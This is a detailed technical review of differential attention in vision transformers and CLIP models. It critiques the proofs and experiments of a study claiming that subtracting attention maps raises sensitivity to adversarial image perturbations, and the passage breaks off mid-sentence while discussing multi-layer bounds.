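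Campos, Maity and colleagues (2026) ran a full-size comparison in *DnA*, training ViT-B on ImageNet with several kinds of attention. Accuracy was 81.1% with ordinary attention and about 81.4% with differential attention. In a video transformer, differential attention raised accuracy by 0.3 to 0.5 points on one human-action dataset and lowered it by up to 0.9 points on another. In a video chatbot, it lowered average accuracy from 78.1% to 76.1%.

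### Shifted images and attacked images

Hammoud and Ghanem also tested robustness to distribution shift, where test images differ systematically from the training images. They used four variants of ImageNet: newly collected photographs (ImageNet-V2), photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong (ImageNet-A), artistic renditions (ImageNet-R) and sketches. Trained on CC12M, DiffCLIP was 2.1 points more accurate than CLIP on average. It was also 2.0 points more accurate on ordinary ImageNet, so it may be a slightly better classifier overall rather than one that is more resistant to shift.

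Like the results of Zimmerli and colleagues, these gains provide little evidence about resistance to white-box attacks, because the test images were not optimised against the model. On COCO, Takahashi and colleagues found higher attack success rates against DiffCLIP than against CLIP.

The word "adversarial" can be confusing because it can refer to either distribution-shifted or attacked images. Campos and colleagues call the pictures in ImageNet-A adversarial examples, but these are natural photographs that nobody altered to fool a model.

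### Competing explanations of the gains

Ye and colleagues compare differential attention to noise-cancelling headphones, which remove the sound common to two signals. Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025), in *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*, tested this account by training their own differential language model and found it only partly right. The two attention maps in a head were very similar overall but agreed less on the 5% of tokens with the highest weights, so subtracting one map from the other cancelled shared weight and kept much of what was distinctive.

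However, the resulting attention was often not more concentrated. Outside the lowest layers, the differential model had fewer weights close to zero than an ordinary transformer, and the absolute values of its weights were spread over more tokens. A substantial share of the weights were negative. Kong and colleagues argue that negative weights make the model more expressive, because it can subtract misleading information as well as ignore it. In one example, the model gave a negative weight to the name of the wrong person in a sentence about two people.

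This doesn't necessarily contradict the retrieval results of Ye and colleagues, who measured how much attention went to a known answer, because a head can favour the answer strongly and still give many other tokens small positive or negative weights. But it means that "sharper focus" is an incomplete description of differential attention. For images, Hammoud and Ghanem's direct evidence of sharper focus is a set of attention maps for two pictures.

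Kong and colleagues propose two further reasons for the gains. The heads in their differential model were less redundant, and the learned λ made training smoother. When they fixed λ, much of the improvement in training disappeared. *NDT* (2026), a study of sentiment analysis, suggests that the two maps help by specialising in different aspects of the input, in which case adding them could work as well as subtracting one from the other.

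Kong and colleagues also obtained gains without subtracting attention maps at all. Their method, DEX, leaves a pretrained model's softmax map in place and changes the head's output O:

$$O' = O-\lambda f(O)$$

where f is a learned linear transformation. After brief further training, DEX raised the average score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 11 language tests from 60.2 to 64.2. The best of the ordinary fine-tuning methods they tried reached 61.9. More than half of DEX's gain came from a single test of pronoun resolution, on which the score rose from 37.5 to 63.5.

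### Version 2

*Differential Transformer V2* (Ye, Dong et al., January 2026) revised the design for large language models. Each head now computes a separate λ for every token, and a sigmoid keeps it between 0 and 1. A λ near 0 leaves ordinary attention almost unchanged, so the model can adjust how much it subtracts for each token.

Version 2 also doubles the number of query heads but not the number of key and value heads. The two attention maps in each subtraction now share keys and differ only in their queries. When Ye and colleagues paired heads with different keys and values, training became unstable.

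Ye and colleagues also removed the rescaling of each head's output, which had been essential in the original design. When a head spreads its attention evenly over n tokens with unrelated values, averaging shrinks the output by a factor of about √n, and the rescaling magnifies it by the same factor. They found that magnifying by about 90, the factor for a text of 8,192 tokens, produced very large gradients late in training. The factor would be 14 for an image of 196 patches.

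After training on a trillion tokens, version 2 had a loss 0.02 to 0.03 lower than an ordinary transformer's. The experiments were still running when Ye and colleagues published these results, and they covered only language models. DiffCLIP and the DiffViT models that Takahashi and colleagues attacked use the original form of λ.

### Designs with positive and negative attention

Subtraction can remove useful information along with the noise. In version a of the three-token example, the object's weight fell from 0.60 to 0.20 because A₂ also gave the object a high weight. Campos and colleagues found signs of this in trained vision transformers. The outputs of the two maps in differential attention were nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96.

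Their alternative, DnA (denoising attention), gives each map its own values. A positive query looks for features of the correct class, and a negative query looks for features that often appear with it but are irrelevant. The head combines them as

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{Q^{+}K^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V^{+}+\alpha\,\mathrm{softmin}\left(\frac{Q^{-}K^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V^{-}$$

where α is learned and softmin is softmax applied to the negated scores, so that the lowest score gets the highest weight. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 become softmin weights of about 0.06, 0.47 and 0.47. With separate values, the similarity between the two outputs fell to 0.32.

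DnA raised ViT-B's ImageNet accuracy to 81.9%, about 0.5 points above differential attention. It needs 100.7 million parameters instead of 86.6 million and about 20% more computation. Campos and colleagues report that ordinary ViTs enlarged to the same size did not match it. DnA also raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 24.1% to 27.7% and lost less accuracy than ordinary attention when the researchers added random noise to the images.

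In *Inhibited Self-Attention*, van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi (2026) argue that differential attention may not be selective enough to stop a vision transformer from relying on the background. Their design subtracts a softmin map from a softmax map of the same scores, replaces negative results with a near-zero value and rescales each row to sum to 1. With scores of 2, 0 and 0 and a subtraction strength of 1, the first token's weight rises from 0.79 to almost exactly 1.

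## Why subtracting attention maps can raise sensitivity

Differential attention subtracts one attention map from another to remove what they have in common. In their ICLR 2026 paper, Takahashi and colleagues argue that this subtraction can amplify the effect of an attack. If a change to the image pushes the two maps in opposite directions, subtracting one from the other adds the two pushes together. They call this the Fragile Principle.

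Suppose λ is 0.8 and an attack raises the first map's weight on a patch by 0.02. If the second map's weight on that patch also rises by 0.02, the combined weight rises by only 0.02 − 0.016 = 0.004. If the second map's weight falls by 0.02 instead, the combined weight rises by 0.036.

### The amplification factor

The gradient of an attention map, ∇A, lists how fast each weight in the map changes as each colour value in the image changes. Its length, ‖∇A‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Because λ is the same for every image, the gradient of the combined map is ∇A₁ − λ∇A₂, and its squared length is

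$$\|\nabla A_1-\lambda\nabla A_2\|^2=\|\nabla A_1\|^2+\lambda^2\|\nabla A_2\|^2-2\lambda\,\|\nabla A_1\|\,\|\nabla A_2\|\cos\theta$$

This is the law of cosines, with θ as the angle between the two gradients. The subtraction cancels most when the gradients point the same way (cos θ = 1). If they point in opposite directions (cos θ = −1), the last term becomes positive.

Two ratios turn this into a comparison with ordinary attention. The first, ρ = ‖∇A₂‖/‖∇A₁‖, is the sensitivity of the second map relative to the first. The other, γ = ‖∇A₁‖/‖∇A_base‖, is the sensitivity of the first map relative to the map in an ordinary attention layer. Dividing the equation by ‖∇A₁‖², taking the square root and multiplying by γ gives

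$$\frac{\|\nabla A_{\mathrm{DA}}\|}{\|\nabla A_{\mathrm{base}}\|}=\gamma\sqrt{1+\lambda^2\rho^2-2\lambda\rho\cos\theta}$$

where A_DA is the combined map. Let κ stand for this amplification factor. The table gives its value when ρ = γ = 1. A λ of 0.2 is the original design's starting value in its first layer, and 0.8 is the starting value in every layer of DiffCLIP.

| Gradients | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.8 |
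|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed (cos θ = −1) | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.80 |
| Perpendicular (cos θ = 0) | 1.02 | 1.12 | 1.28 |
| Mildly aligned (cos θ = 0.2) | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.15 |
| Fully aligned (cos θ = 1) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| cos θ at which the factor is 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Takahashi and colleagues describe negative alignment between the gradients as the key driver of the problem. Their algebra is sound, but it shows that sensitivity can also rise when the gradients aren't opposed. With λ at 0.8, the combined map is more sensitive than an ordinary one whenever cos θ is below 0.4, an angle above about 66 degrees. Perpendicular gradients already raise sensitivity by 28%. Unrelated gradients with many components are usually close to perpendicular, so two maps with unrelated responses would show this increase without opposing each other. Adding the maps would then have the same effect, because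 the term containing cos θ disappears.

The result also depends heavily on γ. If the first map is half as sensitive as an ordinary one, the combined map is only 0.9 times as sensitive as an ordinary one, even with fully opposed gradients. If the first map is more than five times as sensitive, the combined map is always more sensitive than an ordinary one. There is no good reason to assume that γ is 1, since the two models learn different queries and keys, and attention scores were much smaller with differential attention in Ye and colleagues' language models. Takahashi and colleagues report no measured values of γ or ρ.

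A very sensitive second map can raise sensitivity even when the gradients are fully aligned. The published formula for that case is (1 − λρ)‖∇A₁‖, which becomes negative once λρ exceeds 1, so it needs an absolute value. With λ at 0.8 and ρ at 3, the factor is |1 − 2.4| = 1.4, so the difference between the maps is 1.4 times as sensitive as the first map alone.

The derivation applies only to the original form of differential attention. In version 2, λ depends on the token, and therefore on the image, so an attacker can also change how much the head subtracts. The gradient then has an extra term for the change in λ.

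### Whether an attacker can choose the angle

Takahashi and colleagues rearrange the formula into a condition for the combined map to be more sensitive than an ordinary one:

$$\cos\theta<\frac{1+\lambda^2\rho^2-\gamma^{-2}}{2\lambda\rho}$$

The paper presents this as a theorem about the existence of amplifying perturbations and states that an adversary can control ρ and θ. But the gradients of the maps in the formula are calculated at the unaltered image, so in a first-order analysis they stay the same whatever small change the attacker makes. An attacker can alter the angle only by changing the image enough to change the gradients, and γ may then change too.

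The proof is wrong to conclude that some change to the image must bring the angle to the required value just because the angle varies continuously with the image. For example, if cos θ must fall below 0.4 but stays between 0.6 and 0.9 within the attack budget, no allowed change is enough. The condition is still a correct test of whether the combined map is more sensitive at a given image.

### Why training might produce opposed gradients

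Takahashi and colleagues argue that for subtraction to sharpen attention, the two maps must focus on overlapping regions with opposite intensities, so that an informative patch gets a high weight in the first map and a low one in the second. They infer that training encourages the maps' gradients to point in opposite directions, and call this "a functional necessity".

The original design gives this some support. An appendix to *Differential Transformer* derives the gradients for the query and key matrices. The gradients for the second map contain a factor of −λ, while those for the first have no minus sign. So if a higher combined weight on a patch would reduce the loss, training tends to raise the first map's weight there and lower the second's.

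However, these gradients describe how the maps change with the model's parameters, while the angle θ concerns how the trained maps respond to changes in the image. An example with two tokens, an object and its background, shows the difference. The first map gives the object a weight of 0.8 and the second gives it 0.2, as the argument requires. With λ at 0.8, the combined weight is 0.8 − (0.8 × 0.2) = 0.64.

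Now let an attacker slightly change some property x of the image. A softmax weight p changes at a rate of p(1 − p) as the difference between the two scores changes, which is 0.16 for both maps. There are two simple possibilities:

- Raising x raises the object's score in both maps at the same rate. The combined weight then changes at a rate of 0.16 − 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.032.
- Raising x raises the object's score in the first map and lowers it in the second. The combined weight then changes at a rate of 0.16 + 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.288.

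The two heads have identical attention maps on the unaltered image, so they focus equally well on the object, but one is nine times as sensitive as the other. A head can therefore focus well on unaltered images without opposed gradients.

A more limited version of the argument is plausible. When a feature that identifies the object becomes stronger, a useful head should give the object more weight in the first map and less in the second, so the gradients would oppose each other for that feature. When irrelevant texture becomes stronger, a useful head should change both maps in the same way, so that the effect cancels. Training could favour both patterns, and θ would depend on the balance between them.

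Kong and colleagues found that the two maps of a trained language model have similar attention weights, but maps with similar weights can still respond to a change in opposite ways. Takahashi and colleagues measured the maps' gradients in trained models and found that they often opposed each other. Such opposition may therefore be common, although their theory does not prove that training causes it.

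### Cancellation and alignment

Takahashi and colleagues describe a second mechanism, noise cancellation, which removes disturbances shared by both maps. They write that it is independent of gradient alignment. That is true of unwanted weight already present on a clean image, because the head in the example removes the same amount of background weight whether or not its gradients are aligned.

It is not true of a small attack. To first order, an attack ξ changes the maps by J₁ξ and J₂ξ, where J₁ and J₂ are the matrices of partial derivatives. The combined map changes by

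$$J_1\xi-\lambda J_2\xi$$

If an attack ξ disturbs both maps equally, then J₁ξ = J₂ξ and the subtraction leaves a fraction 1 − λ of the disturbance. The two changes point in the same direction, so the maps are positively aligned for that attack, and the amplification factor already includes this cancellation.

The two effects can still occur in the same layer, for different attacks. Suppose brightening one pixel by one step raises an attention weight by 0.02 in both maps, while brightening another raises it by 0.02 in the first map and lowers it by 0.04 in the second. The gradients are negatively aligned overall (cos θ ≈ −0.32). If λ is 0.8, the first pixel changes the combined weight by only 0.004 and the second by 0.052. Random noise would affect both pixels, but an attacker could concentrate on the second. Cancellation may therefore protect a model much better from noise than from a deliberate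 attack. The claim that the mechanisms are independent also matters for stacked layers, where Takahashi and colleagues count cancellation as a separate reduction in each layer.

### From gradients to Lipschitz constants

Takahashi and colleagues use the amplification factor κ to compare the local Lipschitz constants of the two maps:

$$L_{\mathrm{DA}}\le\kappa\,L_{\mathrm{base}}$$

Their proof bounds each constant above by the length of the corresponding gradient, then divides one bound by the other. Dividing two upper bounds doesn't give an upper bound on the ratio. If L_DA is at most 9 and L_base is at most 5, the ratio of the bounds is 1.8, but the actual constants could be 8 and 2, with a ratio of 4. A valid proof would need a lower bound on L_base.

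The bound on each constant is also in the wrong direction. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) explains that the gradient norm at a single point gives only a lower bound, because the constant is the largest such norm. For example, the function x² has a gradient of zero at x = 0, but moving from 0 to 0.1 changes its value by 0.01, so its local constant for a radius of 0.1 is at least 0.1.

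Shrinking the radius towards zero avoids this problem, but the gradient length in the amplification formula still differs from a Lipschitz constant. The length combines a map's responses to all colour values, while a Lipschitz constant measures the largest response to any one change of a given size. Suppose the first map responds only to one pixel, by moving weight in one token's row, and the second responds equally strongly only to another pixel, in another token's row. The gradients are perpendicular, so with λ at 0.8 the formula gives an amplification of 1.28. But no change of a fixed ℓ2 size moves the combined map more than a change of that size could move the first map alone, so the Lipschitz constant doesn't rise.

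A weaker result does hold. If γ and ρ are ratios of the largest responses, and the radius shrinks towards zero, then

$$\gamma\,|1-\lambda\rho|\;\le\;\frac{L_{\mathrm{DA}}(x)}{L_{\mathrm{base}}(x)}\;\le\;\gamma(1+\lambda\rho)$$

If λ is 0.8 and both ratios are 1, the combined map is between 0.2 and 1.8 times as sensitive as an ordinary one, so subtraction can raise or lower the local Lipschitz constant by up to 80%. Even if the published inequality were correct, it would give only a maximum for this relative sensitivity, and a maximum above 1 doesn't show that subtraction raises sensitivity.

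### Larger margins against higher sensitivity

A more sensitive model is not necessarily easier to fool if its margin also grows. Takahashi and colleagues study this trade-off using the certified radius, the distance within which the margin and the Lipschitz constant guarantee that no perturbation changes the prediction. Their formula omits a factor of √2, but this doesn't affect comparisons between two models.

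Let Δm be the margin under differential attention divided by the margin under ordinary attention. Their result for the two certified radii is

$$R_{\mathrm{DA}}\ge\frac{\Delta m}{\kappa}\,R_{\mathrm{base}}$$

Suppose differential attention increases the margin by 20%. With λ = 0.8 and ρ = γ = 1, Δm/κ is then 1.2/1.8 ≈ 0.67 for opposed gradients, 0.94 for perpendicular ones and 6 for aligned ones. The margin would have to grow by 80% to make up for opposed gradients. Takahashi and colleagues write that the increase in sensitivity "often outweighs the margin gain", but they report no measured margins to support this.

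The inequality gives only a minimum for the certified radius, so it cannot show that the radius shrinks. A value of 0.67 would mean that the radius keeps at least two-thirds of its size, and it could have grown. The minimum is also unreliable, because its proof uses the faulty bound on the ratio of Lipschitz constants.

A certificate must also take account of gradients throughout the surrounding region. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) proved an early local guarantee of this kind in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*. For any rival class j, let m_j be the predicted class's lead over it, and let G_j be the fastest rate at which that lead can change at any image within a distance r of the original. No change smaller than the following distance can alter the prediction:

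$$\min\left(r,\ \min_{j}\frac{m_j}{G_j}\right)$$

For example, with a margin of 0.3 and a gradient of 1 at the image, the single-point calculation suggests a safe distance of 0.3. But if the gradient reaches 6 somewhere within r = 0.1 of the image, the guaranteed safe distance is only 0.05.

Takahashi and colleagues extend the result from one layer to a whole model by multiplying the layers' constants. They assume that only the attention layer differs between the models, but separately trained models differ in every layer. The product is also a very loose bound. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Khromov and Singh found it to be about 40 orders of magnitude above the largest gradient norm they observed. Even a valid comparison would currently have little bearing on practical certificates, since Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those of convolutional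 networks.

### Limits of the single-layer theory

Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis treats each map's response as linear. They argue that this is reasonable for typical attacks of up to 8/255, where they expect first-order effects to dominate. But 8/255 is not small enough to guarantee linearity in every model. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) searched within 8/255 of CIFAR-10 images for the largest gap between a network's actual loss and the loss predicted from its gradient. The gap was around 10 for networks adversarially trained with one or two PGD steps, and around 0.1 for networks trained with four or more. These figures are for the loss of adversarially trained convolutional networks, so we can't infer from them how close to linear the attention maps of an undefended transformer are.

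Takahashi and colleagues also analyze the attention map separately from the rest of the model, and they note that other layers may reduce or increase its sensitivity. Within the same layer, an attack also changes the values that the map combines. If an attack shifts every token's value by the same vector, ordinary attention passes on the full shift. With λ at 0.8, the weights in each row of the differential map add up to 0.2, so the head passes on only a fifth of the shift.

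The original design then rescales the head's output to a standard size, which can undo this reduction. If the two maps are identical and respond identically to an attack, the subtraction shrinks both the output and the disturbance to a fifth of their size. Rescaling then enlarges both equally, so the disturbance is as large relative to the output as it would be with the first map alone. The factor of 0.2 for aligned gradients therefore overstates the protection in this case.

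Rescaling can also magnify small disturbances, in inverse proportion to the size of the output. If the subtraction leaves an output with a root mean square of 0.05, rescaling it to 1 can magnify a change 20 times. The design then multiplies the result by 1 − λ_init, which is 0.2 when λ_init is 0.8, so the overall magnification is up to 4. A head whose maps nearly cancel on a clean image could be sensitive even if its gradients are well aligned.

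## Measured attack success against DiffViT and DiffCLIP

In theory, subtracting one attention map from another can make a model more or less sensitive, so its effect on attack success has to be measured. In most of their tests, Takahashi and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often against models with differential attention. The differences were clearest in very small vision transformers and in CLIP models tested on COCO, and slight on ImageNet.

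### The models and attacks

Takahashi and colleagues trained one pair of models, a ViT and a DiffViT with a single attention layer each, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used the same optimiser, learning rate and batch size for both, and started λ at 0.8. They left defences out of the main comparison because these would have changed the models in many other ways. Their theory describes a single attention layer, but a ViT-Base has 12.

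The models in the pair differ in more than subtraction. DiffViT follows the design of Hammoud and Ghanem, who split each head's queries and keys in half to make the two maps, so each map compares tokens using vectors half as long as those in an ordinary head. A model that added its two maps would be a useful control because it would have the same split without the subtraction.

The other pair was CLIP and DiffCLIP, both with a ViT-B/16 image encoder that Hammoud and Ghanem had trained on CC12M. The main text of the robustness study cites Radford and colleagues for the baseline CLIP, which they trained on about 50 times as many image–caption pairs. However, the appendix refers to the matching CLIP that Hammoud and Ghanem released, which is a much fairer comparison. The test images came from COCO and ImageNet.

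Takahashi and colleagues ran PGD attacks on both pairs of models, perturbing either the whole image or a small square patch. They also ran AutoAttack and the Carlini–Wagner attack on ViT and DiffViT, mainly to compare models of different depths. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the model's prediction, even if the original prediction was wrong.

### Single-layer transformers and the choice of λ

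DiffViT had a higher attack success rate than ViT in every single-layer CIFAR test, under both kinds of PGD attack. Takahashi and colleagues present these results as charts, so the exact gaps are hard to recover. On Tiny ImageNet, where they give figures for both models, DiffViT's rate was up to about five percentage points higher at small perturbation budgets and slightly lower at 4/255.

The CIFAR-10 results for different starting values of λ are more detailed. The first three columns below come from Takahashi and colleagues. The last column, calculated from the other three, shows the share of the model's correct answers that the attack could have overturned.

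| Starting λ | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate at 1/255 | Correct answers overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.05% | 40.74% | 31–47% |
| 0.7 | 86.97% | 67.72% | 63–78% |
| 0.8 | 87.00% | 84.98% | 83–98% |
| 0.85 | 85.67% | 75.31% | 71–88% |
| 0.9 | 85.24% | 49.56% | 41–58% |
| 0.95 | 84.68% | 41.64% | 31–49% |

The last column gives ranges because some successful attacks may have changed an answer that was already wrong. At a starting λ of 0.5, for example, the model misclassified 13.95% of the images before any attack. Even if the attack changed all of those predictions, it must also have changed correct answers on at least 26.79% of the images. Counting changes to wrong answers as successes therefore can't explain the large differences between a starting λ of 0.8 and the lowest and highest values.

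The most accurate setting, which started λ at 0.8, was also the easiest to attack, but this is weak evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and robustness because the accuracies are so close. Starting λ at 0.7 instead lowered accuracy by 0.03 points, or three images in 10,000, and the attack success rate by 17 points. Starting it at 0.5 lowered accuracy by about one point and halved the attack success rate.

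The amplification formula doesn't predict the fall beyond 0.8. For given gradients of the two maps, the combined map's sensitivity is the length of

$$\nabla A_1-\lambda\nabla A_2$$

which is the distance between the fixed point ∇A₁ and a point that moves along a straight line as λ grows. Such a distance can shrink and then grow, but it can never grow and then shrink. No fixed angle and no fixed pair of gradient lengths can produce a peak at 0.8, so something else must have differed between the six trained models.

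The formula also explains little of the rise in attack success between starting values of 0.5 and 0.8. With fully opposed gradients of equal length, sensitivity would increase from 1.5 to 1.8 times that of a single map, or by 20%. The increase is larger if the second map is more sensitive than the first, but always below 60%. To first order, a 20% increase in sensitivity has the same effect as a 20% larger attack budget. The DiffViT that started at 0.8 had an attack success rate of 33.10% at 0.25/255 and 63.67% at 0.5/255, so it would reach 40.74% at roughly 0.31/255. The model that started at 0.5 reached that rate only at 1/255. By this rough comparison, it took a budget about three times as large to reach the same rate, so most of the difference must come from changes in the maps' gradients or in the margins.

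Takahashi and colleagues suggest that very large values of λ cancel too much and so reduce the vulnerability. This is possible, but they acknowledge that they varied only the starting value of λ, which the model adjusts during training. The six models may therefore have ended up with values closer together or further apart than they started. The table also gives only one result for each setting, so it doesn't show how much the success rate would vary if the same model were trained again. Retraining the models with different random starting weights would show whether the peak at 0.8 is real.

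### Adversarial training of DiffViT

Takahashi and colleagues also trained single-layer DiffViTs on attacked CIFAR-10 images. The last column of the table below is again calculated. The accuracy under attack must be at least the clean accuracy minus the success rate, which assumes that every successful attack changed a correct answer. It can be at most 100% minus the success rate, which assumes that every unchanged answer was correct.

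| Budget in training | Clean accuracy | Success at 0.25/255 | Success at 0.5/255 | Success at 1/255 | Accuracy under attack at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacked images | 87.00% | 33.10% | 63.67% | 84.98% | 2–15% |
| 0.25/255 | 95.18% | 25.37% | 64.34% | 88.24% | 7–12% |
| 0.5/255 | 89.31% | 17.87% | 44.40% | 76.76% | 13–23% |
| 1/255 | 73.84% | 9.82% | 20.89% | 43.02% | 31–57% |

Training at 0.25/255 helped only against attacks of the same size. At 1/255, the success rate rose from 84.98% to 88.24%. The trained model also had far more correct answers to overturn, so the higher rate does not show that they became easier to overturn. Its accuracy under attack was between 7% and 12%, within the original model's range of 2% to 15%.

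The rise in clean accuracy from 87.00% to 95.18% is harder to explain. Adversarial training more often lowers clean accuracy, as it did here at 1/255. The original DiffViT may have overfitted its training images, and the attacked images may have worked as data augmentation. Bai and colleagues had to use strong augmentation to stop a much larger transformer from overfitting. Differences in the training runs could also have contributed. Treating the eight-point gain as a benefit of adversarial training is risky until someone repeats the result.

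Adversarial training at 0.5/255 gave better results than ordinary training on every measure in the table. At 1/255, the attack success rate was about half that of the original model, but clean accuracy was 13 points lower. Takahashi and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can help but is no "silver-bullet". They don't report results for an ordinary ViT trained the same way, so we can't tell from the table whether differential attention makes adversarial training more or less effective.

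Changing λ seems to have worked better than adversarial training. The DiffViT whose λ started at 0.5 was trained without attacked images, yet the attack success rate against it at 1/255 was 40.74%, slightly below the 43.02% against the model adversarially trained at that budget. Its clean accuracy was also 12 points higher. Either the starting value of λ is an effective defence that takes little compute, or the attack was worse at finding successful changes for that model. Running AutoAttack on all the models in both tables would help distinguish these explanations, because its four attacks fail in different ways.

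### CLIP and DiffCLIP

On COCO, attacks succeeded more often against DiffCLIP than against CLIP at every budget and patch size that Takahashi and colleagues tested. On ImageNet, DiffCLIP was slightly more vulnerable to changes spread across the whole image. It is unclear which model was more robust to patch attacks on ImageNet, but the difference was small. The researchers write that CLIP "marginally outperforms DiffCLIP", which would normally mean that CLIP was more robust, but they present this as a contrast to DiffCLIP's greater vulnerability.

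They suggest that the scale and diversity of a dataset affect how clearly the weakness shows. The models were the same in both tests, though, so their training data can't explain why the gap was smaller on ImageNet. The tests differed in their images and their lists of classes, with 80 object categories in COCO and 1,000 in ImageNet. With so many alternatives, a small perturbation may change either model's answer, which would make the gap between them smaller.

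How successes are counted matters more for CLIP and DiffCLIP than for the small transformers, because both models were often wrong even before an attack. In Hammoud and Ghanem's tests, CLIP classified 31.8% of ImageNet images correctly and DiffCLIP 33.8%. Suppose an attack changes 99% of correct predictions and 60% of wrong ones in both models. Its success rate would be 72.4% against CLIP and 73.2% against DiffCLIP, even though the two models resist it equally on both kinds of image. A slight gap on ImageNet could arise this way.

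The attack's objective adds to the problem because it lowers similarity to the correct prompt without accounting for any other prompt. Suppose a photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.28 with the dog prompt and 0.24 with the cat prompt. A change that lowers these to 0.20 and 0.19 scores well on this objective, but the model still classifies the photograph as a dog. A change that lowers the dog similarity only to 0.25 and raises the cat similarity to 0.26 scores worse, but it changes the classification. An attack that minimized the margin between the two similarities would favor the second change.

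If the model already misclassifies the dog as a cat, lowering the image's similarity to the dog prompt does not directly change the prediction. CLIP and DiffCLIP each misclassified about two-thirds of ImageNet images before the attack. The success rate therefore depends partly on how the attack incidentally changes similarities to the other prompts, which may differ between the two models for reasons unrelated to robustness.

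The objective can still be very effective on images that a model classifies correctly before the attack, as Nie and colleagues' attacks on other CLIP models showed. If CLIP and DiffCLIP trained on CC12M are about as vulnerable as those models, they can differ only slightly on correctly classified images at budgets of 1/255 or above. A clear difference at those budgets would have to come largely from images that one or both models had already misclassified.

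Many COCO photographs also show several kinds of object, so an attack that changes the answer from "dog" to "person" counts as a success even if the picture shows a person walking a dog. For either dataset, a better comparison would be robust accuracy under an attack on the margin, measured on images that both models classify correctly before the attack.

### Sensitivity and opposed gradients

Takahashi and colleagues tested whether the attention maps themselves had become more sensitive by estimating each layer's local Lipschitz constant from random changes to the images. The average estimates were higher for DiffViT than for ViT and higher for DiffCLIP than for CLIP. They peaked in layers with larger λ and varied more between layers than in the ordinary models. Later layers were often less sensitive than earlier ones.

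These results support the claim that subtraction is associated with more sensitive maps. This is a little surprising, because subtraction should cancel random noise better than other kinds of disturbance. Any cancellation wasn't enough to make the combined maps steadier than ordinary ones.

However, sensitivity and attack success didn't always rise together. Layers with higher λ were more sensitive, but among the six CIFAR-10 models, the attack success rate fell once the starting λ exceeded 0.8. The margins and the rest of the network could explain this difference. Comparing each image's estimated sensitivity and margin with the smallest attack that fooled the model would test the connection more directly.

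Takahashi and colleagues also measured how often the gradients of the two maps pointed in opposing directions, defined as having a negative cosine. In DiffCLIP, this happened most often in the first layer but also in later ones. In the single-layer CIFAR models, most cosines were negative. These measurements are the most direct evidence for the proposed mechanism because they come from trained models and don't depend on the argument that subtraction requires opposed gradients.

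But the frequency of negative alignment doesn't measure how strongly the gradients oppose each other. With λ at 0.8 and equally sensitive maps, a cosine of −0.01 gives an amplification factor of 1.29 and a cosine of −1 gives 1.80, yet each counts as one case. Two unrelated gradients would also have a negative cosine about half the time, so only a frequency clearly above 50% suggests more than chance. An untrained DiffViT would provide a baseline for judging whether training produces the opposition.

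The angle is also difficult to measure. A ViT-B/16 with a class token has 197 tokens, so one attention map contains 197 × 197 weights, and its full gradient with respect to a 224 × 224 colour image has about 5.8 billion entries. Researchers can instead reduce each map to a single number and take that number's gradient, but the angle then depends on which number they choose. The sum of all the weights would be useless, because each row of a softmax map adds up to 1 whatever the image shows.

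### Random restarts and the lack of replications

To check whether their PGD results were stable, Takahashi and colleagues repeated the attacks with three random starting points per image. The success rates rose, but DiffViT remained more vulnerable than ViT at every budget, and attacks succeeded at least as often against DiffCLIP as against CLIP. Unlucky starting points therefore probably do not explain the main results.

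Restarts don't address the comparison's other weaknesses, such as the CLIP attack's focus on a single prompt. They also don't show how much two models with the same design would differ after separate training runs. This uncertainty is especially large for CLIP, because the comparison uses one trained model of each kind.

No other group appears to have published a replication. Campos and colleagues released the code for their full-size ViT-B comparison, which covered natural images and random noise but not white-box attacks. Their setup would allow a much more realistic test than a single-layer model on 32 × 32 images.

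New CLIP pairs would also be fairly cheap to train. Hammoud and Ghanem estimate that one ViT-B/16 model takes about ten GPU-days on CC12M and costs roughly $600, so a laboratory could train several of each kind and measure how much they vary. Their two DiffCLIP variants would also help test the proposed cause. If opposed gradients cause the vulnerability, the variant with a smaller starting λ in the early layers should be harder to attack than standard DiffCLIP, because opposed gradients were most common in the first layer. The variant with an ordinary text encoder would show whether changing that encoder contributes to the gap.

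## What stacking layers does at small and large attack budgets

A single differential attention layer can magnify an attack, but practical vision transformers have a dozen layers or more. Takahashi and colleagues argue that stacking layers reverses the effect at small budgets, so that a deep DiffViT resists small changes better than an ordinary ViT. Their experiments at a budget of 1/255 support this. However, their theoretical explanation contains an error, and they also found that attention maps became more sensitive in deeper models.

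### How magnification multiplies with depth

If each layer magnifies a change by a factor of at most L, a stack of D layers magnifies it by at most L^D. With 12 layers, a factor of 1.2 per layer gives a limit of about 9, and a factor of 1.5 gives about 130. Increasing the per-layer factor by 25% therefore makes the 12-layer limit more than 14 times as high.

A factor below 1 would make the change shrink with depth. This is hard to guarantee in a transformer, because the attention step adds its input to its output. If attention alone has a Lipschitz constant of 0.9, the limit for the whole step is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, and the limit for 12 such steps is 1.9^12, or about 2,200.

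These products can be extremely large. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) restricted the size of language models' weight matrices during training, which let them calculate a limit for the whole network. A model with 145 million parameters reached only 21.2% accuracy on internet text when they kept the limit below 10. Matching an ordinary model's 39.4% raised the limit to 10²⁶⁴, but the model behaved far better than that limit suggests. On one batch of text, its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. A model with a lower product therefore isn't necessarily harder to attack.

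### The claimed crossover

Takahashi and colleagues argue that each differential layer cancels part of the disturbance that its two attention maps share. They represent this by a factor α, which is at most 1, and limit the change Δ that leaves layer d by

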